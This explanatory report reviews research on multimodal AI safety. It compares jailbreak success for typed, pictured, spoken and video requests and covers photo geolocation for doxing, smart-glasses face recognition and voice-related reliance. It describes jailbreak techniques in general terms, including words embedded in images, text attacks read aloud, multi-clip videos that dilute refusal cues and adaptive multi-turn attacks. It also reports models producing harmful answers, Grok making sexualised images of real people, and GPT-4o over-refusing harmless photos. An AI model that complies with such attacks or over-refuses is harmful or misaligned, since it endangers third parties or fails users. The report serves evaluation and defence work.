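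Image tests cover some of the risks of video input, because models process video as a series of still pictures. A model that refuses to name a stranger in a photograph has a good chance of refusing when the same face appears in a clip. But image tests miss information that exists only in the sequence. Suppose a man films his neighbour's front door every morning for a week and asks a model to summarise the recordings. Every frame would pass an image test, because each shows only a woman walking to her car. Together, the frames show when she leaves, which days she is away and when the house is empty.

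Sound adds to the difficulty, since a spoken question can change what a harmless clip is used for. A reasonable start would be to adapt the method OpenAI used for speech, by filming requests that the model refuses as text and comparing the refusal rates. The GPT-Live results suggest that such a test would miss the hardest cases, and that developers would also need recordings of how people use a live camera. These are harder to collect with consent than voice recordings, because other people in a user's video usually can't agree to share it.

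## What outside experiments find when the same request arrives in another form

System cards rarely let a reader compare a typed request with the same request in a picture or a recording. Some outside researchers have made that comparison by presenting the same harmful requests in more than one form and measuring how often a model gives a harmful answer. In the best of these experiments, adding a picture made little difference to most models, and typed attacks often worked at least as well as attacks through the newer inputs.

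### The same requests with and without pictures

Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, ran the most closely controlled comparison. Between October 2025 and January 2026, they tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Pixtral Large (from the French company Mistral) and Qwen Omni (from Alibaba in China). Twenty-six experienced red teamers wrote 363 harmful scenarios: 167 about illegal activities, 128 about unethical behaviour and 68 about disinformation. Each scenario had a typed version and a version with a picture, and both used the same strategy to get around the model's refusals. In one pair, the typed version names a singer and asks for her home address, and the other replaces her name with a photograph.

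Two native speakers translated the scenarios into Mexican Spanish and a third checked the result, so each model received every scenario in four forms. Nine American raters scored the English answers and nine Mexican raters scored the Spanish ones, without knowing which model had written them. They used a scale from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), and any rating above 1 counted as a successful attack. The table shows the share of all ratings that counted as successful attacks.

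| Model | English, text only | English, with picture | Spanish, text only | Spanish, with picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5 | 17.7% | 18.6% | 10.5% | 12.0% |
| Pixtral Large | 55.4% | 45.5% | 33.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen Omni | 30.5% | 31.9% | 36.4% | 34.8% |
| All four | 28.8% | 26.7% | 23.1% | 22.6% |

Pictures lowered the success rate for Claude and Pixtral in both English and Spanish, and raised it for GPT-5 in both. For Qwen, they raised it in English and lowered it in Spanish. Most of these changes are small. In English, only Pixtral's ten-point drop is clearly distinguishable from chance in the statistical analysis. In Spanish, Ford and colleagues report an effect for all four models, but no difference in the table exceeds three points.

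The way the red teamers built the picture versions may explain part of this. In 211 of the 363, the harmful words stayed in the typed message and the image was harmless, so a model that had learned to refuse harmful typed requests could still do so. Another 89 put the words inside the image, and 63 paired a harmful image with a harmless or ambiguous caption. The odds of a successful attack were about half as high when the words were inside the image as when they were typed beside a harmless image. That fits OpenAI's report that GPT-4V refused every screenshot of a disallowed request. But the groups contain different scenarios, and some may have been easier to refuse.

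### Reading the odds ratios

The odds ratio for a successful attack on GPT-5 compared with Claude is 1.23 with text only and 1.65 with pictures. Odds are the chance that an attack succeeds divided by the chance that it fails. The ratio divides the odds for GPT-5 by the odds for Claude, so a ratio of 1 would mean they are equal. If an attack had a 10% chance of success against Claude in either form, it would have about a 12% chance against GPT-5 as text and 15% with a picture.

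The ratio rose with pictures both because GPT-5 became less safe and because Claude became safer. Across the two languages, pictures raised the rate at which requests succeeded against GPT-5 from 14.1% to 15.3% and lowered the rate against Claude from about 12% to 10.7%. The combined figures don't show that the comparison reversed between languages. For typed requests, the odds of success against GPT-5 were 1.91 times those against Claude in English but only 0.80 times in Spanish.

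The choice of scenario matters far more than any of these factors. The attacker's odds of success were nearly six times as high in a scenario one standard deviation easier than average.

### How much the language matters

Switching from English to Spanish changed the results more than adding pictures did. Attacks on Pixtral succeeded 50.5% of the time in English and 32.0% in Spanish. The rate fell from 18.1% to 11.2% for GPT-5, stayed at about 11% for Claude, and rose from 31.2% to 35.6% for Qwen. Qwen therefore replaced Pixtral as the most vulnerable model, and a developer in Mexico who relied on the English results would misjudge which of the two was more vulnerable in Spanish.

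Ford and colleagues also conclude that in Spanish, persuasive wording such as role-play becomes less effective and harmful images become more effective. Their main evidence about harmful images shows only that they gained relative to words embedded in an image. Harmful images had 1.38 times the odds of success of embedded words in English and 2.19 times in Spanish, and the reported odds ratio of 1.58 is approximately the second figure divided by the first. It could be above 1 even if both methods worked less well in Spanish. Picture prompts as a whole did work less well there, succeeding 22.6% of the time, compared with 26.7% in English.

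Different people rated the two languages, so differences between raters may explain some of the gap. The comparison between text and pictures avoids this problem because the same nine people rated both within each language.

### How the pattern changed between model generations

The team had already tested earlier models from the same four companies on the same scenarios in English, with seventeen people rating the answers. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 30.1% of typed attacks but only 8.4% of those with pictures. For GPT-5 the figures were 17.7% and 18.6%, so typed attacks succeeded less often than before and picture attacks more often. Claude changed in the same direction, from 14.3% and 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 11.6% and 10.9% for Sonnet 4.5. A stricter or more lenient group of raters should move both figures the same way, so the shift probably reflects a real change in the models.

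Refusals may explain GPT-4o's earlier advantage with pictures. Raters marked 63% of its answers as bare refusals, compared with fewer than 1% of GPT-5's. GPT-4o's bare refusals were much more common when the request included a picture. If it was refusing many requests mainly because they came with a picture, it would have looked safe in this test but frustrated people who sent harmless photographs.

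It is less clear whether the newer models are safer overall. Ford and colleagues report that attack success rates fell in three of the four model families, including from 19.2% for GPT-4o to 14.7% for GPT-5. But the GPT-4o figure covers only English, while the GPT-5 figure averages English and Spanish. In English alone, GPT-5's rate was 18.1%, only slightly lower than GPT-4o's. English rates fell more for Pixtral, from 62.4% to 50.5%, and for Qwen, from 38.6% to 31.2%.

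Even these comparisons depend on who rates the answers. Twelve Americans had rated the English answers, and the team kept nine of them to match the Mexican panel's demographics. In an earlier analysis with all twelve, the attack success rate was 27% for GPT-5 and 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By that count both companies' models had become clearly less safe, whereas with nine raters they had barely changed. About half of GPT-5's failures in the twelve-rater analysis were answers rated only "mildly harmful", the kind on which reasonable people are most likely to disagree. The similarity between text and pictures depends less on the choice of raters. With all twelve, GPT-5's rates were 26% for text and 27% for pictures, and Claude's were 20% and 19%.

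### Typed attacks and image attacks on later models

In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) evaluated two models that generate images and five that answer questions about text and images. They ran the evaluation in January 2026. The table shows the share of answers from those five models that an automated grader, Qwen3Guard, rated safe when the researchers used jailbreaks.

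| Model | Typed jailbreaks | Jailbreaks with images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 54.3% | 97.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 46.4% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.2% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 33.4% | 78.9% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 31.4% | 58.7% |

All five models look much safer against the image attacks than against the text attacks, but the two sets of attacks were not equally strong. For text, the researchers combined 100 harmful requests with each of 30 jailbreak methods, including some that adapt to the model's replies over several turns. GPT-5.2 withstood all 30 methods on only six of the 100 requests. For images, they used 8,138 ready-made prompts from three public collections. They left out image attacks that adapt to the target because generating them is very slow and gives unstable results.

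The table therefore can't show that a model handles a request better when it comes with an image, but it does show something about attackers' options. They can choose from many well-developed text methods that need few resources, while the most adaptive image attacks were too slow even for a research team.

Without jailbreaks, the difference between text and images is much smaller and varies by model. GPT-5.2 gave safe answers to 91.6% of the text tests and 92.1% of the image tests. Gemini 3 Pro did worse with images than with text (82.5% against 88.1%), as did Doubao (72.0% against 82.1%), while Qwen3-VL and Grok did slightly better with images. These text and image tests don't match either, because Ma and colleagues removed easy questions from three of the five text sets but from none of the image sets, and one text set consists of multiple-choice questions about social bias.

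### Text attacks read aloud

*The Alignment Curse* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) came closer to a matched test for speech. The researchers tested five omni models, four of them open-weight and the fifth a version of GPT-4o that accepts audio. They applied three established text jailbreaks to 100 kinds of harmful request and gave the models each resulting prompt once as typed text and once as synthetic speech. For comparison, they also tried four attacks that other teams had designed for audio. An automated grader scored each answer from 0 to 1 according to how specifically and convincingly it complied.

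Harmful requests with no jailbreak scored only 0.04 when typed and 0.05 when spoken, so the models' ordinary refusals evidently carried over to speech. This agrees with what OpenAI found when it converted GPT-4o's text tests to audio.

The three text jailbreak methods averaged between 0.71 and 0.87 when typed and between 0.45 and 0.70 when converted to speech. Attacks designed for audio averaged between 0.23 and 0.62. The converted attacks did about as well as those designed for audio, and the best of them did better. Typed attacks scored highest, including on GPT-4o, where the top score was 0.80 for a typed attack, 0.74 for a converted one and 0.58 for one designed for audio.

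An attacker who can type therefore has little reason to switch to speech, which limits how much misuse a developer could prevent by withholding audio alone. Some devices accept only speech, and Chen and colleagues found that text attacks converted to speech remained effective there too. But for that test they used prompts that had already scored at least 0.75 against another model. The audio attacks in the comparison were not selected this way, so the converted ones may look stronger than they are.

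These experiments also used clear, synthetic voices, so they can't show whether background noise and interruptions would make speech riskier than text. OpenAI had seen GPT-4o's safety behaviour weaken under those conditions.

### Why safety training carries over imperfectly

The leading explanation is that developers do much of their safety training with text, while pictures and sounds reach the model through encoders. If a spoken request produces nearly the same pattern inside the model as the typed one, the model should refuse both. If the pattern differs, the model may understand the request well enough to answer it but not recognise it as something to refuse.

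Chen and colleagues turn part of this idea into a formula. Let P_audio and P_text be the chances of an unsafe answer to the spoken and typed versions of the same attacks. Let δ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of internal representations, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Then:

|P_audio − P_text| ≤ √(δ/2)

When δ is zero, as it is for a cascaded voice system with a perfect transcript, the two chances must be equal. When δ reaches 2, the right-hand side is 1, so the formula no longer rules anything out.

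Their measurements fit the formula. For one text method on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, they estimated δ at 0.02, which allows a gap of at most 0.10. The score fell from 0.84 for typed requests to 0.75 for spoken ones. For another method, δ was 0.22, which allows a gap of at most 0.33, and the score fell from 0.88 to 0.63. On InteractiveOmni, δ was above 3 for every method, and the first method's score fell from 0.83 to 0.35.

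A model that handles speech much as it handles text therefore carries over its weaknesses as well as its refusals, which is the "curse" in the title. As developers make their models better at understanding speech, a jailbreak that works as text becomes more likely to work when spoken. Better encoders can make speech as safe as text, but they can't fix a weakness in the text training.

The researchers published final-layer estimates for only two models and three methods, and they didn't measure pictures. The formula gives only an upper limit on the difference in safety, so there may be little or no difference even when δ is large.

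*Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal representations of four open-weight models. Harmful and harmless videos formed separate clusters. As the researchers added more varied scenes to a harmful video, its representation moved towards the harmless cluster, and the models generally became more likely to comply. This is consistent with the models becoming less able to detect a cue for refusal. But the researchers had compressed each representation to two dimensions to plot it, and they did not test whether moving it back towards the harmful cluster would restore the refusal.

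Pictures made little difference to most of the models that Ford and colleagues tested, and typed jailbreaks worked better than spoken ones. These results don't fit well with the simplest version of the explanation, in which training protects text and leaves every other input exposed, because pictures and speech should then be the easier routes. One likely reason is that an attack also has to survive the conversion. The text method that lost the most effectiveness in speech relies on detailed formatting, which reading aloud can distort. Safety training is also no longer confined to text. OpenAI was already training GPT-4V on requests with pictures in 2023.

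Models may also give text more weight than other inputs. Jain and colleagues cite evidence that several models do this when text accompanies an image. This could make the models more likely to miss a harmful image, but it could also give a typed jailbreak more influence than one inside an image.

The Spanish results are harder to explain. Ford and colleagues argue that safety training taught the models to recognise manipulative wording in English but not in Spanish. If that were the whole explanation, role-play should have worked better in Spanish, where the models would be less likely to recognise it. Instead, it worked worse there relative to prompts that only added noise or distractions. The researchers acknowledge that the translated prompts may just have been less persuasive, and they can't fully rule this out. They could access the models only through APIs, so they couldn't look inside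 them to test their explanation.

### Thin evidence on video

Kang and colleagues gave the same four open-weight models identical harmful material as videos and as separate still frames. Across 1,460 harmful requests, the models gave harmful answers to 66% of the videos on average, compared with 47% of the sets of frames. Good results on still images may therefore overstate how safely a model handles video.

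That finding comes from four small models and computer-generated videos of up to eight seconds. The experiment had no text-only version of the requests, so it can't show whether video is riskier than text. Other research won't settle that question soon, because only four of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulate specifically target video.

### What the success rates leave out

All these experiments used models that developers have since replaced. None tested GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, for example. The difference between pictures and text changed so much from GPT-4o to GPT-5 that a result for one generation is a weak guide to the next.

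The studies also count success differently. Ford and colleagues count any rating above 1 out of 5, while Kang and colleagues count only a 5. In the count with twelve raters, GPT-5's success rate would fall from 27% to 1.4% under the stricter rule. The choice of measure can matter just as much within a single study. In the speech experiments, one converted attack drew responses with no stock refusal phrase 94% of the time but scored only 0.45 for harmfulness, so many of the answers were probably vague or useless.

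Automated graders make mistakes. Qwen3Guard labelled 80.8% of GPT-5.2's answers to typed jailbreaks as refusals but only 54.3% as safe, so it must have labelled at least a quarter of all the answers as both refusals and unsafe. Ma and colleagues point out that a model can refuse and then supply harmful content anyway. Some answers surely did, but the grader may also have labelled some refusals unsafe merely because they discussed the request. Kang and colleagues checked their grader against ten human annotators, which gives more reason to trust it.

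Products often have safeguards that these tests leave out. Researchers who run an open-weight model on their own machines test the model alone, and those who use an API can't tell which filters are active. When Kang and colleagues added a filter that had each model check one random frame before processing a video, the average attack success rate fell from 67% to 17%. A developer would also need to know how many harmless videos the filter blocks. But real attackers can keep trying. Ford and colleagues gave each request one turn, while the attacks that worked most consistently for Ma and colleagues adapted over several turns.

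Published results probably overstate how easily attacks succeed, because teams have much more reason to write up a new attack that works than one that fails. This bias may be stronger for images, audio and video than for text, because showing that a new kind of input is vulnerable is publishable in itself. The comparison by Ford and colleagues is less prone to it, since they reused a fixed set of scenarios and reported both forms of every request. The small differences they found between text and pictures therefore deserve more weight than the larger ones in papers that introduce a new attack.

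## What user studies and reports after release show

Tests of refusals and jailbreaks end when the model answers, but some harms depend on what a person does next. A listener might change her vote, or a man might use a photograph to find where his former partner now lives. Researchers can study such effects by running experiments with people or by examining what happened after a product was released. An experiment can isolate the effect of a voice, but only for the people and weeks it covers. Ordinary use involves far more people, but much of what goes wrong is never recorded.

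### Whether a spoken argument persuades more

Some of GPT-4o's red teamers feared that false information would be more persuasive if the model spoke it, especially in an emotional tone. OpenAI studied spoken persuasion and published the results before the general release of Advanced Voice Mode, while it was still in limited alpha.

OpenAI measured how far GPT-4o's voice could shift the hypothetical party preferences of more than 3,800 people in US states where forecasters considered the Senate race safe. Participants listened to an audio clip or held a conversation, with either GPT-4o or a human speaking. The AI clips shifted preferences 78% as much as the human clips, and the AI conversations shifted them 65% as much as conversations with a person. A week later, the effect sizes were close to zero, at 0.8% for AI conversations and −0.72% for AI clips. OpenAI then played participants clips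 arguing the opposite case to limit any lasting influence.

OpenAI rated GPT-4o's voice as low risk for persuasion and its text as just inside medium risk. The two ratings come from different studies, so they don't show that the model persuaded better in writing. The text study compared AI articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers on selected political topics. The AI material was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons, but not overall. To isolate the effect of the voice, OpenAI would have had to give the same argument to one group in writing and to another aloud.

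The result also applies only to the 2024 version of GPT-4o. A current voice model may be much more persuasive. OpenAI has since removed persuasion from the framework that prompted the study.

### Four weeks of talking to ChatGPT

OpenAI named emotional reliance as a risk in the GPT-4o system card and suggested that the model's voice might increase it, but reported no measurements. After launch, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI measured it in a trial, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned each person to type, talk to a voice with a professional manner ("neutral"), or talk to a more expressive and responsive one ("engaging"). They also assigned topics. Some participants could discuss anything, while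 others got a daily prompt that was either personal, such as what they were most grateful for, or impersonal, such as how historical events shaped technology.

The clearest result specific to voice is that people used the chatbot for longer when they talked than when they typed. The text group averaged 4.35 minutes a day, the neutral voice group 5.56 minutes, and the engaging voice group 6.16 minutes, which is 42% more than the text group.

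After adjustment for time spent with the chatbot, both voice groups ended the month less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than the text group. The differences were small, about a twentieth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people vary) for loneliness. The advantages also faded with heavier use. At high daily use, people using the neutral voice socialised less with other people and used the chatbot more compulsively than people who typed for as long. Across all groups, people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it.

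The results on heavy use are weaker evidence than the random assignment suggests, because participants chose how long to talk. Someone having a lonely month may talk to a chatbot more, in which case the loneliness causes the use. This also complicates the comparison between voice and text. Voice made people stay longer, so six minutes a day was typical in the engaging-voice group, but only unusually keen users typed for that long. If keen users tend to be lonelier, adjusting for time spent makes voice look better than it is.

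The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether either kind of chatbot is better than none. The voice versions also had their own instructions about manner and content, while the text version kept ChatGPT's default behaviour, so some of the differences may come from the words and not the sound. The heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes a day, while a ChatGPT Plus subscriber can now talk to GPT-Live for three hours.

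A newer paper, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), reports on a 28-day trial with the same nine combinations of medium and topic, but it does not aim to compare voice with text. It shows how much an assigned topic can change what people talk about. Emotional support made up 43.1% of conversations among people given personal prompts and 9.6% among those who could choose any topic.

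### Emotional conversations in ordinary use

OpenAI also studied people who chose to use voice. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers to search 398,707 conversations from late 2024 for emotional signs such as affectionate language or pet names. Most of these signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text.

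That large difference doesn't show that voice makes people more attached, because people who want company may be more likely to choose voice than people who want a spreadsheet formula. The trial avoided this problem by assigning people to voice or text, and it found slightly less dependence with voice when usage was equal.

In the same data, ChatGPT's older cascaded voice mode set off the classifiers slightly more often than Advanced Voice Mode, which processes sound directly. So there is no sign here that a model has to hear a user's tone for conversations to become emotional. Phang and colleagues caution that Advanced Voice Mode was new and people may not yet have been used to it.

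A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional signs, so an average across all users could hide problems among a few. The researchers therefore followed about 6,000 heavy users, each of whom had ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. They also surveyed more than 4,000 people. Heavy users were slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend, though most did not. The survey probably missed some of the people who relied on voice most, because it appeared only on ChatGPT's website and Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

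By the time of GPT-Live, OpenAI was scoring the model's answers for emotional reliance before launch, but those scores can't show whether people become more dependent.

### Finding where a photograph was taken

OpenAI named and measured this risk in 2023. It found that GPT-4V generally could not narrow a location further than the city, and concluded that this made someone less likely to find a person's precise location with the model alone. Outside tests at the time gave similar results. Bellingcat, a group that investigates events using publicly available material, tested Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard. It reported on the Global Investigative Journalism Network's website that Bing imitated human investigators' methods but could not locate images on its own.

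That conclusion was out of date in less than two years. *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (Jay, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test built from Google Street View images in February 2025. Two months later, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which reason about an image before answering, and asking ChatGPT where a photo was taken became a public trend. Eliot Higgins of Bellingcat, quoted by Willison (2025), said that models had "improved dramatically" since 2023. He compared the change to replacing a hand whisk with an electric one, since investigators still have to check the result.

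PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025) includes OpenAI's response, which listed identifying locations in emergencies among the new models' benefits. The company also said it trained the models to refuse requests for private information, had safeguards against identifying private individuals in images, and acted against abuse. Safeguards against identifying people do little to protect someone from a stalker who already knows her name and is looking for her address.

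Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Doxing via the Lens*, using 500 photographs from California, including selfies and pictures of homes. On average, reasoning models placed 11.6% of them within 564 metres of where they were taken, the distance California law uses to define "precise geolocation". That was about twice the rate for people without special training. Accuracy was 11 percentage points lower for private spaces such as homes and gardens than for pictures of people in public places, so tests on street scenes may overstate the danger for the photographs people most want to protect.

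Newer models were not always better at identifying where a photo was taken. When Bellingcat retested 24 models in August 2025, GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high, according to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*. Google's AI Mode did best and was the only model to recognise the Dutch beach town of Noordwijk, which GPT-5 Pro placed in France. The test used only 20 holiday photos, so other tests might rank the models differently.

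Four studies from the second half of 2026 give more recent figures: *GeoAgent*, *GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang), *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues) and *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues).

| Study | Images | Result for a leading model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 500 photos from California | GPT-5: 22% within 564 m, given three guesses | Reasoning models averaged about 15% with three guesses |
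| *GeoAgent* | Scenes the model could explore | Gemini 3 Flash: median error of 5 km | Human reference: 996 km |
| Zhang and Wang | Street photos from 30 city centres | Gemini 3.6 Flash: 47% within 1 km at hard sites, 92% at easy ones | Claude Opus 5: 34% and 85% |
| Shi and colleagues | 525 ordinary outdoor photos without landmarks | Gemini 3 Flash: 26% within 1 km, 58% within 25 km | GPT-5-mini: 17% and 48% |
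| Mao and colleagues | 42 championship rounds of GeoGuessr, a location-guessing game | Claude Opus 4.8: 4,352 points out of 5,000 | Better of two finalists: 4,770 |

The photos Shi and colleagues used are probably the closest to what people post online, since they include residential streets and exclude anything that gives the location outright. Their method cost between 12 and 17 cents per image. Zhang and Wang report higher rates, but for busy city centres and in a test that required the model to answer. They also used the models' results to sort the sites into hard and easy, which exaggerates the gap between the two groups.

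Whether the models beat humans depends on which humans they are compared with. In *GeoAgent*, the human reference had a median error of 996 km. The GeoGuessr finalists scored the equivalent of a 70 km error. They had one minute per round, while the models could take up to 40 steps to look around, but only the finalists could place their guesses on a map.

A capable model can still score low if it declines to answer. On a second set of locations, which Mao and colleagues chose themselves, GPT-5.2 averaged 4,324 points when it answered but only 1,243 overall, because it declined to guess on the rest. Such refusals might protect people, but a developer can't rely on them unless the model still refuses when users rephrase the question.

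The models are much worse at confirming an exact spot. Zhang and Wang tested whether five of them could tell if a photo was taken within 150 metres of a named place, and none could reliably distinguish the right place from others nearby. When a model wrongly accepted a location, its stated confidence was at least 80% in 83.8% of cases. A model might therefore narrow a search to the right neighbourhood but confidently identify the wrong person's house.

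OpenAI's 2023 test covered this risk, but its result is now out of date, and the GPT-5.5 Instant card doesn't include a newer one. Refusing every question about location would block uses that OpenAI and Bellingcat value, so developers would need to measure how well a model can tell a news photograph from a picture of someone's front garden.

### Identifying strangers through camera glasses

OpenAI also named this risk for GPT-4V and measured how often the model refused to identify people. But that test covers only what the model does by itself. Suppose a man wearing camera glasses photographs a woman on a train, and a separate face search engine finds her name. He can then ask a chatbot to summarise what the web says about that name. The chatbot never receives her photograph, so a 98% refusal rate on photographs doesn't protect her. Android Authority's *Meta could soon bring facial recognition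 to its smart glasses* (2026) notes that earlier experiments had shown that people could use Meta's glasses for doxing, or exposing someone's private details.

Meta's planned Name Tag feature would have put facial recognition into the glasses themselves. The company considered trying it first at a conference for blind people but never did, according to ARY News' *Meta plans facial recognition for smart glasses as early as this year* (2026). When the project became public in February 2026, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, urged federal and state regulators to block it. EPIC (2026) called the feature a grave risk to privacy and safety.

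In June, outsiders found that much of the system already existed. *Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline* (Buchodi, 2026) describes three face recognition models in the glasses' Android app. Buchodi ran the app's own code on a test photograph, and it detected a face, matched it and displayed "Person Recognized". But the feature did not appear for ordinary users, and Buchodi saw no sign of Meta sending identities to the test account. *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) reports that WIRED also examined the code and found that Meta had added core parts as early as January. It also reports Meta's response that it was only exploring the technology.

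Meta deleted the system soon after WIRED's report. According to *Meta Deletes Face-Recognition System From Its Smart Glasses App After WIRED Report*, Name Tag compared faces with a database on the user's own device, which is narrower than searching the whole internet. But it also cropped and stored the faces it didn't recognise for later processing, and these could have included people who had only walked past the wearer.

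This is good evidence of what Meta had built, but it doesn't show that anyone used Name Tag to identify a stranger. It also exposes a gap in the tests that developers publish for language models. The app's recognition models were separate from Meta's chatbot, so testing the chatbot's refusals would not have revealed them.

### What blind users gained

The benefits of image input are also hard to capture in refusal tests. Some of the most detailed accounts of these benefits come from the 2023 Be My Eyes pilot. One tester told OpenAI that logos and pages in books "took on new meaning", and said how much it meant to hear relatives described, including some who had died. OpenAI concluded that the tool could help meet the informational, cultural and employment needs of the 500,000 blind and low-vision people who used Be My Eyes.

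Testers requested 25,000 descriptions a day, which is better evidence of a benefit than the testimonials because people tend to abandon tools that don't help them. But the number of requests doesn't show how often a description let someone complete their task, and OpenAI gives no success rate for everyday tasks. In a direct test, blind people would sort their post or find the right tin, with and without the tool, and researchers would count both successes and mistakes. The test should also compare the tool with calling a sighted volunteer, since many users have that alternative.

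OpenAI also said it hoped one day to let blind users identify people as well as hear descriptions of their faces. A blind woman might gain a great deal from hearing through her glasses that a colleague is walking towards her. The colleague may be happy with that, but the glasses would also scan the faces of strangers who have had no chance to object.

### Why incident reports give no rate

News stories describe a few harmful events but usually don't say how often people used the input, so they can't show how common harm is relative to use. They also miss many events. A woman whose former partner found her new flat from a photograph may never learn how he did it, and even if she does, a journalist has more reason to write about the first such case than the fiftieth. Some harms, such as sexualised edits of uploaded photos that people post in public, are easier to notice, so the number of reports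 partly reflects how visible each harm is.

Much of the harm would have happened without these models, so counting all of it wouldn't show how much image input adds. Shi and colleagues cite a US Justice Department estimate that 2.7 million residents aged 16 or over were stalked using technology in 2019, before any of these models existed. Researchers would also need to know how many stalkers succeeded only because they used a model.

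For location-finding, a developer could estimate exposure by multiplying four numbers:

harmful events = photos uploaded × share of requests seeking a private person's location × share answered accurately × share that lead to harm

Suppose users upload 10 million photos a day, including one in 10,000 to find out where a private person is, and the model's answer is within a kilometre of the right place for a quarter of those. The model would then give about 250 answers that accurate a day. If one in 100 of them led to harm, two or three people a day would be harmed.

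A developer could publish the first three numbers for each model and type of input. OpenAI has already shown it can collect this kind of data. In 2023 it sampled traffic from GPT-4V's alpha to study requests to identify people. Phang and colleagues later ran about 36 million automated classifications on more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them.

For such figures to be useful, the developer would also have to publish its classifiers' error rates, measured on a sample that people have checked by hand. With requests this rare, false alarms could outnumber real cases, as they could for GPT-4o's voice filter. Phang and colleagues checked their classifiers against only a small set of internal examples, and the classifiers analysed English transcripts, so they couldn't detect distress in a voice. The developer should also report how many users made the flagged requests, because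 250 requests from one person are a very different problem from 250 requests spread across as many people.

The fourth number is the hardest to get because the harm happens after the chat log ends. Developers could learn something from complaints and police requests, and researchers could survey stalking victims. A survey of the product's users would miss many of these victims, because they will never have used it.

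## Whether staged rollouts and restricted access reduce exposure

Exposure is the number of times people use an input multiplied by the chance of harm per use. Restricted access usually lowers the number of uses, while a filter makes each use less likely to cause harm. A staged rollout lowers the number of uses only until it ends. After that, it reduces exposure only if the developer found and fixed a problem during the early stage, and rarer problems are less likely to be found.

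### What a small release can catch

Be My AI's 16,000 testers requested 25,000 descriptions a day, so a harm that occurs once in 10,000 uses would happen about 2.5 times a day. OpenAI counted 500,000 blind and low-vision Be My Eyes users. If all of them had used the tool as often as the testers did, they would have made about 781,000 requests a day, and the harm would have happened about 78 times a day. Limiting the tool to 16,000 people would therefore prevent about 75 harmful events a day during the pilot.

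A developer has to see a problem at least once to fix it. If the chance of harm per use is p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, that chance reaches 95% when n is about 3/p.

| Chance of harm per use | Uses needed to see it with 95% probability | Time needed at 25,000 uses a day | How often it would happen among 500,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1.2 days | 78 times a day |
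| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 120 days | About 5 times a week |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1,200 days | About once every 13 days |

A pilot of this size would find the common problem within days but would take more than three years to find the rarest. For Be My Eyes, one such event every 13 days might be tolerable if the harm was minor. But if ChatGPT's 150 million weekly users had one conversation each, the same rate would mean about 15 harmful conversations a week.

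The calculation also assumes that someone notices every harmful event. If testers notice and report only one in ten, the developer needs ten times as many uses, 300,000 instead of 30,000. Blind testers can miss mistakes, so the pilot probably took longer to reveal them than the table suggests.

### Testers who differ from later users

A larger problem is that early users may not behave like later ones. Before OpenAI released Sora, its video generator, in December 2024, it gave early access to more than 300 people from over 60 countries. According to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), they made more than 500,000 requests in nine months. That many requests should reveal any harm that occurs more often than about once in 170,000 requests, provided that later users make similar requests. But OpenAI worked with artists, designers and film-makers, who had little reason to upload a photograph of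 a former partner to humiliate her.

The number of people in a pilot can matter more than the number of requests. If one user in 1,000 would misuse an input, a group of 300 has only a 26% chance of including such a person, however many videos the group makes. The group would need about 3,000 people for a 95% chance.

There is good evidence that a few people can cause much of the harm. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, studied Grok, xAI's chatbot, which edits photographs for users of the social network X. They confirmed 1,526 conversations in which a user asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok made one. These came from 839 users, about 4% of those who asked Grok for images. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the cases, and a pilot could easily include no one like them.

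Red teaming partly makes up for this. Sora's red teamers made more than 15,000 test videos and found gaps in the filters for uploaded pictures, including cases where Sora could turn an acceptable picture into a prohibited video. They could show OpenAI that such misuse was possible, but not how many customers would attempt it.

### Limits on copying real people

If a developer can't find out in advance how often people will misuse an input, it can restrict the riskiest use. OpenAI did this with Sora, which accepts pictures and video as well as text. In December 2024 it let only some users upload images or videos of people. Associated Press' *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024) describes these users as a small set of invited testers. OpenAI barred them from uploading pictures of minors, and said it would monitor the testers closely and adjust its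 safeguards as it learned.

OpenAI imposed tighter limits on Sora 2. According to the *Sora 2 System Card* (September 2025), the company was releasing the model by invitation and restricting all video uploads and any image of a photorealistic person. The main exception was a feature called cameo, which let people opt in to having their likeness used and control what others did with it.

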